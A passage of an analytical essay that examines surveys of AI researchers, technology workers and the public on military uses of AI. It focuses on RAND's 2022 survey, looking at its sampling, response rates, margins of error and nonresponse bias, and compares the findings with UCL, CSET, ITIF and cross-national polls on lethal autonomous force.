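For the same reasons, the smaller number of signatures in 2026 than in 2018 does not show that opposition has declined. The 2018 letter was about a contract that Google already held, and the 2026 count was taken within weeks of the dispute. Surveying researchers and following the same people when their employer took on a disputed project would better test whether they act as they said they would. Zhang and colleagues recommended surveying the same respondents repeatedly, though to track changes in attitudes rather than conduct.

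### A larger survey without the same question

A team at University College London later surveyed many more researchers but did not repeat the 2019 question. The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI-related papers in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of those invited (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The paper gives a response rate of 7.6 percent, which corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the survey.

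The team's paper covers military AI only in a question about how government funding should change in different areas. Researchers clearly favored healthcare and education, with "much weaker enthusiasm for military AI." This is consistent with the earlier survey's findings on trust, but the question doesn't measure opposition to weapons. A respondent could think the military already had enough money for AI, or that hospitals needed it more, without objecting to military research. None of the 13 main findings in the team's longer report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), is about military use.

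O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents to name their biggest worry about AI. They sorted the answers into about 50 categories, none of them specifically for weapons or military use. The largest was malicious use, at 11 percent, and the example they quote from it mentions "armed forces" alongside criminals and profit-hungry corporations, so that category probably includes some concern about the military. Because respondents could name only one worry, a researcher who would resign over autonomous weapons could still have answered "misinformation."

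## Software engineers' comfort with different military uses in the RAND survey

RAND set out to survey the companies where the protests had started, and published its report, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, in 2022. Edwards (2022) reports in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* that 1,178 people answered between December 2020 and April 2021. They were staff of three large technology companies, alumni of leading computer science departments, and software engineers at defense contractors. Two Pentagon offices paid for the work, the Joint AI Center and the Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*, part of its request for permission to run the survey, put the cost at $650,000 over 18 months.

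James Ryseff, who led the project, identified the three companies as Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a recruitment plan with the same title as the report. RAND's published findings call them "Silicon Valley" firms, although Microsoft and Amazon are based in the Seattle area. The plan included the alumni because people with the skills to build AI may prefer startups to large companies. It included the contractors' engineers for comparison, because they had already chosen defense work.

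None of these criteria required anyone to work on AI, and a full-time job at Google was enough to qualify. But RAND's abstract concludes that most "U.S. AI experts" do not oppose the Pentagon's basic mission or many military uses of AI. That goes beyond the sample, which is better described as technical staff at companies and from universities that are strong in AI.

### The planned survey and the actual one

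Ryseff's plan listed ten groups and 5,000 responses, including 1,000 from the general public. The public sample was meant to show whether engineers, who understand the technology, have different ethical concerns from other people. It seems to have been dropped during the approval process. A Department of Defense notice from July 2020 gave a total of 5,210 participants, but the supporting statement gives 4,210 and lists only engineers, defense industry employees and focus groups. The published results don't include the public either.

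RAND aimed for about 4,000 survey answers and got less than a third of them. A second *Supporting Statement*, on statistical methods, assumed that 10 percent of those invited would respond and suggested that this might be too pessimistic. At that rate, 40,000 invitations would have been enough. CSET reports an actual response rate of 1.1 percent, which implies about 107,000 invitations.

The researchers planned to recruit people through purchased contact lists and targeted advertisements on sites such as LinkedIn, and they acknowledged that this would not produce a probability sample. They also overstated how precise the results would be. Their statement gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points for 100 answers, but that is the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance errors. The 95 percent margin is about 10 points. If RAND's 1,178 respondents had split evenly into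 three groups, each group's figures would have had a margin of about 5 points, not counting any bias from who chose to answer.

### How the scenarios differed

RAND described a range of ways the military might use AI and asked respondents how comfortable they were with each. The scenarios varied in how far they were from the battlefield, how destructive the action was, and how much a human oversaw the AI.

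Two of the scenarios CSET mentions differ mainly in whether AI recommends lethal force to a person who makes the decision or uses it unsupervised. Respondents had significant concerns about both, and 71 percent were uncomfortable with the unsupervised version. If everyone answered that question, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 68 to 74 percent. CSET calls respondents "uniformly uncomfortable" with this use, but that can only describe each of the three groups as a whole, since 29 percent of individuals did not express discomfort.

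Distance from the battlefield seems to have mattered less to respondents for uses that would not kill anyone. They were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with the category RAND called "Protective and Non Battlefield Uses." It included both auditing financial transactions, which is office work, and optimizing battlefield supply chains, which directly supports troops in combat. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but the result resembles the 2019 finding that few machine learning researchers opposed logistics software.

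The same category included help in natural disasters and, more surprisingly, the use of force to intercept unmanned weapons. An AI system that shoots down a drone destroys a machine, so respondents' different reactions to interception and unsupervised lethal force suggest that they objected to killing people more than to force itself. But their reactions may also reflect the fact that interception is defensive, or an assumption that a person supervises it, which CSET's description doesn't specify. The figure covers the whole category, so respondents may have been less comfortable with interception than with disaster relief.

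About a third of staff at the three technology companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to RAND's key findings, which an Argentine university reprinted in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. Edwards gives the figure as "at least 33 percent," so a third may be the lowest of several results for different companies or scenarios. This is much lower than 71 percent, probably because most of the lethal scenarios kept a person in charge. The two figures also cover different groups, since the 71 percent includes alumni and contractors' engineers.

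### War, leaders and military service

Nearly 90 percent of respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies from foreign aggression. They answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In each group, more than 75 percent saw China and Russia as serious threats, and more than 66 percent saw cyberattacks as a critical threat.

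These answers show that most respondents are not pacifists, but defending an ally under attack is one of the easiest uses of force to support. An engineer could favor it and still object to drone strikes elsewhere, or to letting software decide whether to use force.

Respondents had little trust in leaders of any kind. They trusted the chief executives of technology companies only slightly more than elected officials and the heads of federal agencies. This could make military contracts harder for a company to defend, since employees who distrust their managers have little reason to believe assurances about how the Pentagon will use their work. RAND planned focus groups to explore the reasons for this distrust, and one draft question was what chief executives might try to hide from their employees.

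Less than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20 percent of the engineers at contractors. The recruitment plan may explain part of this gap, because it allowed the researchers to select contractors' engineers by security clearance, which veterans are more likely to have. The Silicon Valley figure fits Zegart and Childs's claim that people in technology have little contact with the military. But these respondents were comfortable with many military uses of AI, so a lack of personal ties does not necessarily produce hostility.

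### Whether the survey rules out a divide

RAND's first key finding was that no "unbridgeable divide" appears to exist between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. This is a weak claim, because the two sides might have found a compromise even if most engineers had rejected every lethal use. The survey also did not sample Pentagon officials, so it could compare technology workers with engineers at defense contractors but not with the Pentagon.

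In *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, Voss and Ryseff (2022) compared the language of the two sides' official documents. They found that the two differed most in their emphasis on a sense of duty, and also differed widely on hierarchy. The two were closer on three other dimensions, including the one associated with innovation and adaptability. But official documents show how institutions present themselves, and an engineer may care little about the values in a company's documents.

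A narrower version of RAND's conclusion, that most technology workers accept many military uses, depends on who answered the survey. If people uncomfortable with lethal uses were half as likely to respond as everyone else, the formula applied earlier to CSET's results would put their true share at the technology companies at about 50 percent instead of a third. In that case, roughly 0.7 percent of the uncomfortable people and 1.5 percent of the others would have responded.

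The survey's sponsor gave some people a reason not to respond. In a draft invitation, Ryseff told recipients that the Pentagon's Joint AI Center was funding the survey and that the Defense Department would have access to the responses. He promised not to reveal their names, but RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide* acknowledged in its data protection plan that job titles and employment histories might identify some people. An engineer who distrusted the Pentagon could have deleted the email or given a milder answer. The invitation also offered a "chance to inform important U.S. government policy decisions," which may have appealed to critics, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

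To reduce nonresponse bias, the researchers mainly planned to emphasize how much the topic mattered to engineers. This could have made the bias worse, because the added responses may come mostly from people who already care about military AI, and their views may be unusual. The researchers also planned up to three reminders. They decided against paying respondents because they couldn't afford an amount that would motivate people with such high salaries.

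RAND reported the discomfort with lethal uses and the low trust in leaders, so none of this suggests that it hid unwelcome results. As with CSET's experiment, the contrast between scenarios is more reliable than the level of comfort with any one of them. If critics of the military were underrepresented, the true share of engineers uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force would be higher than 71 percent. For the true share to be only half, engineers uncomfortable with this use would have to be about 2.4 times as likely to respond as the rest.

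A large minority of employees can also affect a company's decisions. In 2018, about one in twenty Google employees signed a letter protesting Project Maven, and within months the company decided to leave the project. The same could happen at a company where a third of the staff are uncomfortable with lethal uses, even if most of their colleagues would accept the work.

RAND recommended that the Pentagon work with technology companies on defense against cyberattacks, which engineers already regard as a serious threat. It also recommended that the Pentagon consider telling engineers more about how it would use AI. The first recommendation follows fairly directly from the survey answers. The second assumes that the details would reassure engineers, but they might further worry those who object to unsupervised lethal force.

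### Comfort, willingness and behavior

In its later comparison, CSET argues that the two surveys measured different things. RAND asked how comfortable people were with military uses of AI, which is an attitude, while CSET asked whether they were willing to work on Pentagon projects, which CSET calls "behavior."

People can be comfortable with a military use of AI but unwilling to work on it, and what they say they are willing to do may also differ from what they do. Nobody in CSET's survey had to accept or turn down a real assignment. The survey's closest measure of behavior was respondents' own reports of whether they had worked on Pentagon projects before.

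To measure behavior, a researcher would need records of what engineers did, such as how many applied to join a military project or transferred out of one. Companies have these records but rarely have a reason to publish them.

The comparison concludes that both surveys found most technology professionals "comfortable and willing to work on DOD projects," although it also states that RAND did not measure willingness. For CSET's survey, "most" is correct only if neutral respondents count as willing. RAND's description of its own report also mentions respondents' "willingness to contribute" to Pentagon projects, but the report's key findings contain no figure for willingness.

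### The same concern among the public

RAND's results include no public sample, so other polls are needed to tell whether discomfort with unsupervised lethal force is peculiar to engineers. In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, 79 percent of American adults said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 percent of both Democrats and Republicans. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 people online for ITIF on February 25, 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The dispute probably doesn't explain the result, since 56 percent had heard little or nothing about it.

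The public objected more to using such weapons than to studying them. Forty-nine percent wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, 21 percent supported deployment, and 13 percent opposed even research. The parties differed more on this question, with 35 percent of Republicans and 16 percent of Democrats supporting deployment. Three-quarters of all respondents thought AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, so some of them might accept autonomous weapons if the technology improved.

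A poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation produced a similar figure. Rocco reports in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that 75 percent agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. This statement is easier to accept than ITIF's because human judgment can be involved without a person making every final decision.

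The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and Taiwan, in January 2026. It asked about three lethal and three non-lethal military uses of AI. Each set included one use in which AI supported a human's decision, one in which it acted with a human in the loop, and one in which it acted autonomously. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

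Engineers can object to unsupervised killing without special knowledge of AI, though their reasons may differ from other people's. The surveys can't show which group objects more, because RAND's 71 percent were uncomfortable with a use of AI, while ITIF's 79 percent supported a rule. AI also progressed rapidly in the five years between the surveys.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. Across all six uses, the strongest predictor of support was the belief that AI is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as dangerous but necessary. If the link with perceived benefits also holds among engineers, who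 probably think better of AI than most people do, they should accept more military uses than the public. RAND could have tested this by presenting the same scenarios to the 1,000 members of the public it originally planned to survey.
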